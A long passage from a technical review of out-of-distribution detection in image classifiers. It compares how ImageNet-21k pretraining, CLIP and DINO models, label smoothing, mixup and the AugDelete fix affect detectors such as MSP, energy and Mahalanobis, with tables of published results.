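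Pretraining also raises classification accuracy, but that doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement in detection. A pretrained ViT-S with an accuracy of only 81.4% has an FPR95 of 31.7%, lower than that of any model in the study trained on ImageNet-1k alone. The best of those, EfficientNetV2-L, is 85.7% accurate and has an FPR95 of 34.6%. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise concluded that pretraining helps both by raising accuracy and by producing features better suited to detection.

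### Why the pairs are not a controlled experiment

The two models in a pair often differ in more than their data. The pretrained SwinV2-B takes 384×384-pixel images while the other model in its pair takes 256×256, and the ConvNeXtV2-B pair has a similar mismatch. In the results of Bitterwolf and colleagues, raising DeiT3-B's input resolution from 224 to 384 pixels lowered its FPR95 on NINCO by 5 to 6 points with the plain Mahalanobis detector. Resolution could therefore explain part of the improvement in the SwinV2-B and ConvNeXtV2-B pairs. It doesn't explain the two largest reductions in the table, which are for ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, because resolution is the same within each of those pairs.

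Pretraining also adds training time, and the learning rate and augmentation may change along with the data. Each entry comes from one published checkpoint, so the table can't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

The size of the benefit also depends on the detector. With MSP, DeiT3-B improves by only 3.8 points, while the other four improve by 18 to 22. With the plain Mahalanobis detector, SwinV2-B improves by 6.3 points and ViT-B by 23.9.

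### Do transformers benefit more than convolutional networks?

Fort and colleagues suggested that pretraining helps ViT more than BiT, but they tested only pretrained models. Bitterwolf and colleagues have results with and without ImageNet-21k. These are their AUROCs on NINCO:

| Backbone | MSP, 1k only | MSP, 21k first | Mahalanobis, 1k only | Mahalanobis, 21k first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 81.4 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 95.0 |
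| BiT | 80.1 | 82.2 | 71.2 | 90.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.1 | 87.9 | 85.2 | 90.9 |
| SwinV2-B | 80.4 | 86.3 | 86.2 | 88.0 |

Transformers do not consistently make better use of pretraining than convolutional networks. Of the two original models, ViT gains more than BiT with MSP (5.8 points against 2.1), but BiT gains more with the Mahalanobis detector (19.4 points against 8.5), partly because it starts so low. ConvNeXt-B gains slightly more than ViT with MSP and slightly less with the Mahalanobis detector. In the comparison with Mahalanobis++, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B improve by almost the same amount.

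### Five versions of the same ViT

ImageNet-21k pretraining doesn't guarantee good detection, even with a fixed architecture. The 2025 study by Müller and Hein includes five ViT-B/16 models, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The names in the table refer to training recipes, and "augreg" is short for augmentation and regularisation. The last three columns give the average FPR95 over the same five test sets.

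| ViT-B/16 version | ImageNet-1k accuracy | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| augreg | 84.5 | 46.5 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| original | 81.8 | 44.6 | 30.9 | 27.5 |
| DeiT3 | 86.7 | 55.9 | 39.8 | 32.5 |
| miil | 84.3 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 30.4 |
| augreg2 | 85.1 | 55.3 | 54.2 | 38.2 |

With the plain Mahalanobis detector, the results range from 25.7% to 54.2%, a wider gap than pretraining produced in any of the five pairs. The two most accurate versions perform worst with both MSP and Mahalanobis++, and the least accurate version performs best with both.

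The most informative comparison is between augreg and augreg2. Both start from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint, so they have the same architecture, pretraining data and initial weights. They differ in the learning rate and augmentation used for fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. That difference doubled the error rate of the plain Mahalanobis detector, to 54.2% for augreg2. This is worse than the 49.6% for the ViT-B/16 that was never trained on ImageNet-21k.

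Normalising the features reduces the gap between augreg and augreg2 from 28.5 points to 9.9. Much of this gap therefore comes from a mismatch with the detector, but not all of it, since augreg2 is also 8.8 points worse than augreg with MSP.

### 296 ViTs with varied training

An earlier study, *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024), comes closer to a controlled experiment. It tested 296 base-size ViTs on NINCO and the unit tests. Steiner and colleagues had trained 222 of them from scratch on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, systematically varying the amount of augmentation, dropout and weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero during training). They then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet-1k for 20,000 steps, at a learning rate of either 0.01 or 0.03.

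The networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were the best detectors. Some had an FPR95 of about 40% on NINCO even before fine-tuning, a level that no network trained only on ImageNet-1k reached with any detector. After fine-tuning, the best had an FPR95 below 30%. Both groups used the same architecture and range of recipes, so this is good evidence that pretraining itself improves detection, at least for ViTs. The comparison still doesn't separate the effect of more varied data from that of more training, because 300 epochs on ImageNet-21k take about eleven times as many steps as 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k.

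The Mahalanobis detector's performance depended heavily on training details. The table shows the range of FPR95 across the ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and its last column gives the average over the 17 unit tests.

| Weight decay in pretraining | Fine-tuning learning rate | NINCO | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 28.5–41.9 | 0.0–1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 30.9–47.2 | 27.5–83.1 |
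| 0.03 | 0.01 | 29.6–51.1 | 0.0–57.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 31.6–52.3 | 32.1–77.7 |

The training recipes' ranges on NINCO overlap heavily, but their results on the unit tests differ clearly. Every model trained with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01 rejected nearly all the synthetic images, while every model trained at the higher learning rate wrongly accepted more than a quarter of them.

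Accuracy and even NINCO results can barely change when a model starts failing the unit tests, as happened with one checkpoint. Fine-tuned at 0.01, it had an accuracy of 84.5% and an FPR95 of 31.9% on NINCO, and it made no errors on the unit tests. Fine-tuned at 0.03, it had slightly worse accuracy (83.9%) and FPR95 on NINCO (34.1%), but it accepted 48.1% of the synthetic images and failed 14 of the 17 tests.

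Müller and Hein suggest that stronger weight decay during pretraining gives the features a useful structure, and that a small learning rate preserves it. The checkpoints before fine-tuning partly support this. On NINCO, their FPR95 ranged from 38.6% to 67.3% with the stronger weight decay and from 55.8% to 86.8% with the weaker one. But fine-tuning improved every checkpoint, so it must do more than preserve existing structure.

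Max logit was much less sensitive to the recipe. On the same ImageNet-21k models, it accepted at most 2.3% of the synthetic images. It did worse on NINCO, where its FPR95 ranged from 43.3% to 61.7%. The Mahalanobis detector can do considerably better there, but the only way to tell whether a particular network suits it is to test the pair on simple images.

### Why MLP-Mixer no longer looks strong

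MLP-Mixer came close to ViT in the 2021 CIFAR comparison, but it does badly on ImageNet. Müller and Hein (2025) tested a Mixer-B/16 whose average FPR95 was 63.3% with the plain Mahalanobis detector, even though it was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. With the normalised version, Mahalanobis++, its FPR95 was 52.5%, the worst of all 44 models. It also failed all 17 unit tests with the plain detector and ten with Mahalanobis++.

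The order of Mixer and BiT also reverses between CIFAR and NINCO. With the Mahalanobis detector, Mixer was well ahead of both BiT models on CIFAR, but on NINCO its FPR95 is 73.4%, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues got 50.0% for BiT-M. The two studies average the NINCO images slightly differently, but their results for the same 224-pixel ViT differ by only 0.6 points, so the averaging can't explain the 23-point gap.

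Mixer's low accuracy is the most likely reason. On CIFAR-100, it was within 0.6 points of ViT in accuracy, but on ImageNet-1k, this Mixer reaches only 76.6%, compared with 81.8% for the original ViT-B/16. Most of its disadvantage disappears in a fairer comparison with ViT-Tiny, a similarly accurate transformer (75.5%) that was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k. With MSP, Mixer scores 71.5% and ViT-Tiny 70.7%. With Mahalanobis++, Mixer trails by 4.5 points on average and by 2.2 on NINCO.

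This checkpoint may also be a poor example of the architecture. Its accuracy is barely above the 76.4% that Tolstikhin and colleagues got from a Mixer-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k alone, so pretraining seems to have helped it little. The study tested no other Mixer.

### CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-02

The first results showed that more pretraining data does not always improve detection. The remaining 74 models in the 2024 study began as CLIP, which learns by matching hundreds of millions of images with their captions, and were then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Müller and Hein found that detectors based on distances between features failed on these models, often with an FPR95 above 90%. Max logit worked best, but even with it, many CLIP models were at most slightly better than models trained only on ImageNet-1k.

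CLIP compares images and captions by the angle between their vectors. Müller and Hein suspect this gives its features a structure that doesn't suit the usual detectors. The 2025 results support this, since normalisation, which leaves only the direction of a feature vector, helps CLIP models a lot. The table gives the average FPR95 over the five test sets.

| Model | Pretraining before ImageNet-1k | Accuracy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
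|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | captions, then 12,000 classes | 86.2 | 43.2 | 28.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | captions, then 12,000 classes | 88.2 | 28.2 | 22.4 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | captions, then 12,000 classes | 88.6 | 27.1 | 22.0 |
| SigLIP, 400 million parameters | captions | 89.4 | 28.8 | 24.5 |
| EVA-02-S | hidden parts of images | 85.7 | 36.6 | 35.4 |
| EVA-02-B | hidden parts, then ImageNet-21k classes | 88.7 | 25.5 | 21.0 |
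| EVA-02-L | hidden parts, then ImageNet-21k classes | 90.1 | 19.7 | 17.7 |

After normalisation, the base-size CLIP model is level with the augreg ViT-B/16, which had 28.3%. SigLIP, which is trained on captions in a similar way to CLIP, also does well. EVA-02-L has the lowest average of all 44 models, but the convolutional ConvNeXtV2-L is only 1.1 points higher. At base size, EVA-02 and ConvNeXtV2 tie at 21.0%.

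These CLIP models had an advantage over the ones from 2024, though, because they also learned to classify about 12,000 ImageNet classes before the final fine-tuning. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested CLIP models with and without this extra step. It lowered the best FPR95 on NINCO from 49.1% to 40.1% for one version of CLIP and from 53.7% to 39.1% for another. The ViT pretrained only on ImageNet-21k still did better, at 27.5%.

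Labels for many different classes may therefore matter more than the number of images. A comparison of two versions of EfficientNet-B7 also hints at this. One was trained with the 300 million extra images of JFT, using a method called noisy student, in which a teacher network labels the extra images with ImageNet-1k classes. This version saw far more photographs but learned no new categories. Its accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 84.9% for the version without the extra images, but its best FPR95 on NINCO was slightly worse, at 55.7% compared with 53.7%.

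EVA-02-S also suggests that pretraining with labels helps detection. It was pretrained on ImageNet-21k images without their labels, and its error rate with Mahalanobis++ is 3.7 points higher than that of the supervised ViT-S, although its classification accuracy is 4.3 points higher. But labels are not the only factor, since DeiT3-S was pretrained with them and has a higher error rate than both, at 42.4%.

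### DINOv2 and DINOv3

DINO models have no class logits until someone adds a classifier, so *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) tested the original DINO only with detectors that work without a classifier.

DINO's much larger successors, DINOv2-g and DINOv3-7B, are good detectors, but they aren't clearly better than much smaller models. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues got a best FPR95 of 68.7% from DINOv2-g, which has 1.1 billion parameters. The supervised ViT-B/16 did almost as well with less than a tenth of the parameters. DINOv3-7B came first on that set, but only 0.6 points ahead of the much smaller EVA-02-L.

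DINO features can also detect out-of-distribution images without fine-tuning. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied a version of the Mahalanobis detector that needs no class labels to DINOv3 features. The average AUROC over nine image tasks rose from 98.4% with the small model to 99.0% with the base model and 99.4% with the large one. Most of the tasks were too easy to separate the models, with scores at or near 100%. On the small model's worst task, the score rose with size from 86.4% to 97.0%, but on another task it fell from 99.7% to 98.3%.

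The version of DINO can matter more than its size. On that second task, DINOv2 scored 82.9% and DINOv3 scored 99.0%, both at base size. These results don't contradict the finding that fine-tuning helps ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, because the networks and tasks are different.

### Has pretraining already shown the model the unfamiliar classes?

A common objection is that pretraining on ImageNet-21k makes the out-of-distribution detection test unfair. If a network learned to recognise fur seals during pretraining, they are not really new to it, even if its final classifier has no such class. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this problem for CIFAR, and it also applies to NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked each NINCO class against ImageNet-21k and found that 55 of the 64 overlap.

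If this overlap caused the improvement, pretraining should help much more on those 55 classes than on the other nine. The table shows how many percentage points pretraining lowers FPR95 in each group, calculated from their results. A negative number means pretraining made detection worse.

| Backbone | Mahalanobis, 9 new classes | Mahalanobis, 55 overlapping | MSP, 9 new classes | MSP, 55 overlapping |
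|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 24.9 | 33.8 | 13.5 | 18.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.3 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 18.3 |
| SwinV2-B | 18.8 | −1.8 | 6.1 | 20.9 |
| DeiT3-B, 384 pixels | 16.3 | 9.1 | −2.5 | 6.8 |
| BiT | 42.3 | 32.1 | 4.5 | 12.1 |

With the Mahalanobis detector, four of the five backbones improve more on the classes absent from ImageNet-21k than on the overlapping classes. The fifth, the ViT, still improves by 24.9 points on the absent classes. With MSP, all five improve more on the overlapping classes, which is consistent with the objection. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference between the groups overall.

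The check is weak because nine classes is a small sample. Error rates vary widely between classes, so one or two unusual classes can shift the average of nine by several points. The two groups also differ in difficulty, even for models without pretraining.

SSB's classes come from ImageNet-21k, so if familiarity with the test classes were the main cause, pretraining should help at least as much on SSB as on NINCO. With Mahalanobis++, Müller and Hein's results imply average reductions of about 12 points on the hard half of SSB and 22 points on NINCO for the five base-size pairs.

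However, 41.6% of the images in the hard half of SSB contain an ImageNet-1k object. If pretraining doesn't change the acceptance rate for these images, the whole 12-point reduction comes from the other 58.4%, whose acceptance rate would fall by about $12/0.584 \approx 20$ points. This is close to the reduction on NINCO, so under this assumption the SSB results show no sign of an extra benefit from overlap.

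A direct test would remove the overlapping classes from ImageNet-21k and repeat the pretraining, which none of these studies did. The overlap may not be a problem for some users. If a camera is likely to capture ordinary objects that ImageNet-21k covers, pretraining on them is an advantage. The concern is greater for objects that no pretraining set contains, such as a new product or a rare defect.

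The unit tests are the clearest evidence that overlap is not the whole explanation, since black rectangles and random noise are not ImageNet-21k classes. With Mahalanobis++, pretraining reduced failed tests from 15 to 0 for ConvNeXt-B, from 6 to 0 for both SwinV2-B and ConvNeXtV2-B, and from 15 to 3 for DeiT3-B. DeiT3-S, which also benefited least on natural photographs, went from 10 failures to 11.

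## How do label smoothing, mixup and other training choices change the confidence signal?

Two networks with the same architecture and the same ImageNet-1k training images can differ by more than ten points of AUROC because of the training recipe alone. Much of that difference comes from label smoothing and mixup, which both soften the training labels. The usual recipes for DeiT, Swin and ConvNeXt include both, while the original ResNets and DenseNets were trained with neither, so published backbones often differ in their training labels as well as their architecture. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, point out that label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that researchers often apply it by default without mentioning it.

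### Label smoothing sets a finite target

Label smoothing takes a small share $\alpha$ of the correct class's target probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. If $y$ is the correct class, the targets are

$$t_y = 1-\alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K}, \qquad t_k = \frac{\alpha}{K} \quad (k \neq y).$$

With 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_k t_k \log p_k$, is lowest when the probabilities equal the targets. Because softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to $e^{z_y - z_k}$, the ideal gap between the correct logit and any other is

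$$z_y - z_k = \log\frac{0.9001}{0.0001} = \log 9001 \approx 9.1.$$

Ordinary training has no such ideal gap. Suppose all the wrong classes have a logit of 0 and the correct class has a logit of $g$. The two losses are then

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \log(1 + 999e^{-g}), \qquad L_{\text{smoothed}} = \log(1 + 999e^{-g}) + 0.0999\,g.$$

The ordinary loss keeps falling as $g$ grows. Raising $g$ from 9.1 to 15 lowers the ordinary loss from 0.105 to 0.0003 but raises the smoothed loss from 1.01 to 1.50. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) analysed the same contrast in linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*. If the classes are linearly separable, ordinary training pushes the logits towards infinity, whereas smoothing makes them cluster around a finite value.

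AUROC would stay the same if the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images shrank in proportion, so a lower ceiling is not harmful in itself. But smoothing pushes down the top logit mainly on training images that the network classifies correctly. The gradient of the loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - t_k$, so smoothing adds a downward push of 0.0999 to the top logit of a correctly classified image. If the top class is wrong, its target rises only from 0 to 0.0001, which adds practically no push. For images that the network gets wrong with probability $P$, the average downward push is $\alpha(1 - P - 1/K)$.

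Smoothing therefore suppresses the top logit most on the images the network is most likely to classify correctly. Xia and colleagues trained ResNet-50s and small ViTs from scratch, varying only the smoothing strength $\alpha$, and found that smoothing made the network's own mistakes harder to detect in both architectures. Detecting unfamiliar classes is a different task, and the argument applies to it only indirectly because OOD images never appear in training.

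*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Cheon, 2020) offers an older explanation of why label smoothing can worsen OOD detection. It compares smoothing with outlier exposure, which trains the network on unfamiliar images to spread its probability evenly over the classes. Label smoothing trains the network to do a little of the same on familiar images, which makes the two kinds of image harder to tell apart. In tests on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, smoothing always worsened detection.

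Soft labels can also help, depending on what they contain. Lee and Cheon used no outliers when they trained a DenseNet to imitate a network trained with outlier exposure, yet the DenseNet matched its teacher's AUROC of 94.19% on SVHN. Galil and colleagues also found that distillation improves detection. A teacher's soft labels carry information about each image, while label smoothing gives every wrong class the same small probability.

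### Mixup rewards intermediate confidence

When mixup blends a dog and a car equally, the ideal output is 0.5 for each class, so their logits should be equal. For a 70:30 blend, the ideal gap between the two logits is only $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. CutMix, a variant, pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label in proportion to area. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows that blending labels also acts as label smoothing.

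Mixup can make a network less confident on unfamiliar images, but this helps detection only if confidence on familiar images falls less. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reported that networks trained with mixup were noticeably less confident on unseen classes and on random noise, which suggested that mixup would help. But when *RegMixup* (2022) tested two convolutional networks on CIFAR, plain mixup lowered the AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 88.61% to 84.24%.

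RegMixup keeps the ordinary loss on unblended images and adds the mixup loss as a second term. It beat ordinary training in all 12 comparisons, so the harm from mixup seems to come from replacing unblended images rather than from the blended images themselves.

### Old and new weights for the same networks

Torchvision, a widely used model library, offers two sets of ImageNet-1k weights for many of its networks. The newer set was trained for longer, with label smoothing, mixup, CutMix and other changes. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) compared the two sets. The table gives the AUROC of the max logit score, averaged over near-OOD images (NINCO and the hard half of SSB) and far-OOD images (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O).

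| Backbone | Accuracy, old | Accuracy, new | AUROC, old | AUROC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 80.9 | 83.0 | 72.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 83.9 | 75.7 |
| WideResNet-50 | 78.5 | 81.6 | 83.9 | 67.4 |
| RegNet | 80.4 | 83.0 | 83.4 | 75.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 80.3 | 77.3 |

Every network became more accurate, and all but one became worse at detection. The partial exception was MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, whose near-OOD AUROC rose from 72.0% to 73.9% while its far-OOD score fell.

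The direct evidence for this trend covers only convolutional networks, though Xiong and colleagues say it also holds for transformers. They tested Swin-T, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt only with weights from the newer kind of training recipe and had no older version to compare.

ResNet-50 lost 13.1 points on far-OOD images and 7.3 on near-OOD images, even though the far-OOD sets are mostly less contaminated with ImageNet-1k objects. The contamination in the hard half of SSB could in principle explain part of the drop. *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports that on iNaturalist plants, one of the cleanest sets, the max logit's FPR95 rose from 30.6% with the original ResNet-50 to 77.5% with the new weights.

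### Which part of the recipe does the damage?

To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, adding one element of the new recipe at a time and training each version with three random seeds. Besides max logit, the table includes KNN, a detector that uses the distance from an image's features to those of its $k$-th nearest training image instead of the logits.

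| Addition to the old recipe | Accuracy | Max logit AUROC | KNN AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| Label smoothing | 86.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Mixup | 87.1 | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| CutMix | 86.3 | 82.5 | 85.2 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 86.9 | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| Random erasing | 86.5 | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 87.0 | 86.8 | 85.7 |
| Longer training | 87.0 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| Averaging weights over training | 86.4 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
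| Full new recipe | 88.1 | 82.0 | 86.6 |

Only the additions that change the labels do much harm to detection with the max logit. Random erasing, which blanks out part of an image, and TrivialAugment, which applies a random distortion or colour change, don't change the labels and lower performance by about 0.2 points. With KNN, no addition reduces performance by more than 1.4 points, and the full recipe doesn't reduce it at all.

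CutMix causes most of the harm that Xiong and colleagues attribute to "mixup", their name for CutMix and plain mixup together. The drop from plain mixup is only half a point at the strength in the recipe, which mostly produces blends dominated by one image, but 5.2 points at the strongest setting they tried. Label smoothing has a less regular effect, with AUROC rising slightly from 84.0% at an $\alpha$ of 0.1 to 84.7% at 0.5, then falling to 81.3% at 0.95.

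Xiong and colleagues trace the loss to unequal changes in the logits. Suppose a familiar image has a top logit of 20 and an unfamiliar one has 15. If both fall by 40%, they become 12 and 9, and the order stays the same. If the familiar one falls by 40% and the unfamiliar one by only 15%, they become 12 and 12.75, and the detector ranks them in the wrong order. They prove that AUROC can't improve when the logits of familiar images fall by a larger fraction, provided those logits are not negative. Their measurements show this pattern for label smoothing and mixup, and almost no change in the logits with random erasing or TrivialAugment.

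The proof does not explain why familiar images lose more, though the gradient argument above gives a reason in the case of label smoothing. For mixup, Xiong and colleagues found that the max logit could hardly separate strongly blended images from OOD ones, and that mixup training brought the scores of clean images closer to those of the blends.

### Why the energy score suffers most

ResNet-50 loses much more AUROC with some detectors than with others. The table gives AUROCs on the same ImageNet-1k test sets as before, and its last column shows the effect of AugDelete, a fix that Xiong and colleagues propose.

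| Detector | Old weights | New weights | New weights with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.6 | 77.0 | 81.6 |
| Max logit | 83.0 | 72.8 | 83.1 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 52.9 | 81.8 |
| KNN | 80.6 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

Detection with the energy score falls almost to chance, possibly because smoothing leaves the score with a much narrower range than the max logit. If we again assume, as in the derivation of the ideal gap, that the wrong classes have logits of 0, an image that fits the smoothed target perfectly has a max logit of 9.1 and a negative energy of $\log(9001 + 999) \approx 9.2$. An image that matches no class has a max logit of 0, but its negative energy is still $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ because a thousand small terms add up. The max logit therefore has a range of about 9 units, while the energy score has a range of only 2.3.

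The training loss doesn't control the common level of all the logits, and shifts in that level can easily hide differences within a range that small. These shifts also affect the max logit, but its range is wider. They cancel out in MSP. The order of the losses in the table is consistent with this explanation, though nobody has tested it directly.

### How AugDelete works

AugDelete replaces only the final linear layer and takes three steps:

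1. Run the training images through the backbone once, without augmentation, and store their features.
2. Continue training the final layer on these features with ordinary labels, without smoothing or mixup. Xiong and colleagues used 15 epochs.
3. Compute the detection score from the new logits.

This takes little compute because the backbone stays fixed. With ResNet and Swin-T, 10% of the training images gave most of the benefit, and 20% to 30% gave nearly all of it. ResNet-50's accuracy dropped only from 80.9% to 80.3%, while its max logit AUROC returned to the level of the old weights.

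The repair also changes how backbones compare. These are max logit AUROCs for models trained with the newer kind of recipe:

| Backbone | Before AugDelete | After AugDelete |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 80.2 | 86.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.9 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.8 | 83.1 |
| WideResNet-50 | 67.4 | 80.3 |

The old ResNet-50, at 83.0%, scores higher than the two transformers and ConvNeXt do before AugDelete, but lower than all three do after it. ViT-B/16 moves from 4.6 points behind ConvNeXt to 1.7 points ahead without any change to either backbone. Across all eight networks with new weights, the gap between worst and best shrinks from 13.1 points to 6.4, so about half of the apparent difference between these backbones came from how their final layers were fitted.

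The same repair works outside torchvision. A ResNet-50 from timm, another popular library, improved from 82.4% to 88.1%.

But some damage remains in the features. NNGuide, a detector that combines energy with the similarity to nearby training images, had an AUROC of 86.7% with the old ResNet-50 and 65.8% with the new one. AugDelete raised the new model's score only to 77.5%. Retraining the whole network without augmentation for 15 epochs didn't solve the problem either, and for Swin-T it worked worse than retraining only the final layer.

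*One Model, Many Behaviors* reports that the total variance of features on ImageNet images is 4.2 times as large in the original ResNet-50 as in the one with new torchvision weights. In networks trained with mixup, it is 2.4 times as large as with the new weights, and in those trained with CutMix, 1.3 times. The new weights also produce about a hundred times as many near-zero features.

For people who can train from scratch, Xiong and colleagues propose AugRevise, a revised recipe that drops label smoothing, keeps the clean images alongside the blended ones, and adds a loss that makes clean images score higher than blended images. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached an AUROC of 84.8% and an accuracy of 77.7%. It beat the old weights on both measures but was 3.2 points less accurate than the new weights.

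### Accuracy and detection within one architecture

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger examined a much wider range of training recipes in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They collected 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1k and tested each with 21 detectors on eight test sets: the five in Xiong's comparison, the unit tests, and two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. None of the recipes was designed for OOD detection. The table shows some of the models, with AUROCs averaged over all detectors and test sets.

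| Training | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, least accurate model | 54.6 | 70.6 |
| Original recipe | 76.2 | 89.1 |
| AutoAugment | 77.5 | 89.5 |
| Mixup | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| timm A2 | 79.9 | 86.7 |
| New torchvision recipe | 80.9 | 74.3 |

Out-of-distribution detection improves with accuracy up to the original model's accuracy (Spearman correlation 0.38), then declines slightly above it (−0.08). The correlation over the whole range is 0.04.

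The rising part of this pattern comes mainly from adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. Stronger adversarial training worsens both accuracy and detection, so the rise is weak evidence about networks that are inaccurate for other reasons.

Among recipes that exceed the original accuracy, accuracy correlates only weakly with out-of-distribution detection, and detection performance differs widely. AutoAugment and AugMix, which distort or recolour images without changing their labels, detect out-of-distribution images slightly better than the original recipe. Mixup is about as accurate as either but more than five points worse at detection. This is consistent with Xiong's ablation, although Krumpl and colleagues compared published models, which often differ in training length too.

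Krumpl and colleagues then divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The category of OOD images (near, far, greyscale or synthetic) accounted for 34.22%, the interaction between model and detector for 21.05%, the model alone for 9.69%, and the detector alone for 7.08%. The interaction is the part of a result that we can't predict from the average quality of the model and of the detector. For example, on ResNet-50, Energy beats KNN by 2 points with the old weights but loses to it by 27 with the new ones.

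When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, where nearly all the detectors perform poorly, the interaction's share rose to about a third. These percentages depend on the mix of models and detectors, and 15 of the 56 models were trained adversarially.

They also tested four ViT-B/16 models trained only on ImageNet-1k: DeiT, an augreg model, one pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, and one trained with SAM, an optimiser designed to find weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. These ViTs were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection on average. Four models are too few to show whether more accurate ViTs are better or worse at detection, and because all four training recipes differ, the effects of label smoothing and mixup can't be separated from those of other training choices. The average also includes several detectors developed on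 ResNets, which puts ViTs at a disadvantage.

### Why accuracy still predicts detection across architectures

The near-zero correlation among ResNet-50s seems to conflict with the 0.65 that Galil and colleagues found across 525 models. This is partly because models with different architectures often gain accuracy from a larger or better network, which can improve the features for both classification and OOD detection. ResNet-50s share an architecture, so they can gain accuracy only from training, and some of the most effective training recipes change the labels.

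The choice of detector matters as well. Galil and colleagues relied mainly on MSP, which benefits directly from accuracy. Averaged over the 56 ResNet-50s, Krumpl and colleagues found that MSP separated correctly classified images from OOD ones with an AUROC of 90.72%, but misclassified images with only 67.70%. The overall AUROC is the average of these two numbers, weighted by accuracy $a$:

$$\text{AUROC} = 90.72\,a + 67.70\,(1-a).$$

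If nothing else changed, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would add 2.3 points. For KNN, the two numbers are 89.13% and 83.96%, so the same accuracy gain would add only 0.5 points. Training with label smoothing or CutMix can easily cancel gains of this size by changing the scores themselves.

Fixing the architecture doesn't always remove the correlation, however. Among the ViT-B/16 models Müller and Hein tested that were trained only on ImageNet-1k, accuracy and max logit performance on NINCO had a rank correlation of 0.88. Stronger augmentation and dropout improved both. These models differed in augmentation only during the first stage of training, and all were then fine-tuned in a similar way. The fine-tuning may have protected their logits much as AugDelete does, but no experiment has tested this.

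## Why does the Mahalanobis detector work on some backbones and fail on others?

The Mahalanobis detector works very well on some backbones but does worse than MSP on others that classify just as accurately. Müller and Hein build their explanation around one such pair, SwinV2-B and the augreg ViT-B/16, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. SwinV2-B is more accurate (87.1% against 84.5%), but with the Mahalanobis detector its FPR95 on NINCO is 58.2%, compared with 31.3% for the ViT. With MSP, SwinV2-B has the lower FPR95, at 48.2% against 56.8%, so its problem is specific to the Mahalanobis detector.

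Müller and Hein trace the failures to the Euclidean length of the feature vectors, $\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$. In SwinV2-B this length varies a lot from image to image, and the Mahalanobis distance varies with it, whether or not the image is in-distribution. This variation doesn't show up in classification accuracy, because if the biases in the final layer are small, doubling a feature vector roughly doubles every logit and the top class stays the same.

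### Two assumptions about the features

The detector treats the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud, which involves two assumptions:

1. The features within a class follow a multivariate normal distribution.
2. All classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

Under these assumptions, feature vectors from the same class should have nearly the same length. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th principal direction of $\Sigma$ and $\mu_i$ the class mean's component in that direction. Then

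$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\phi\rVert^2 = \sum_i (\lambda_i + \mu_i^2), \qquad \mathrm{Var}\lVert\phi\rVert^2 = \sum_i (2\lambda_i^2 + 4\mu_i^2\lambda_i).$$

The mean and variance of a feature vector's squared length both grow in proportion to the number of features, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. With two independent Gaussian features of mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length averages 2 and its standard deviation is also 2. With 1,024 such features, the squared length averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45. The length itself is then about 32, give or take 0.7, so most samples lie in a thin shell around the mean.

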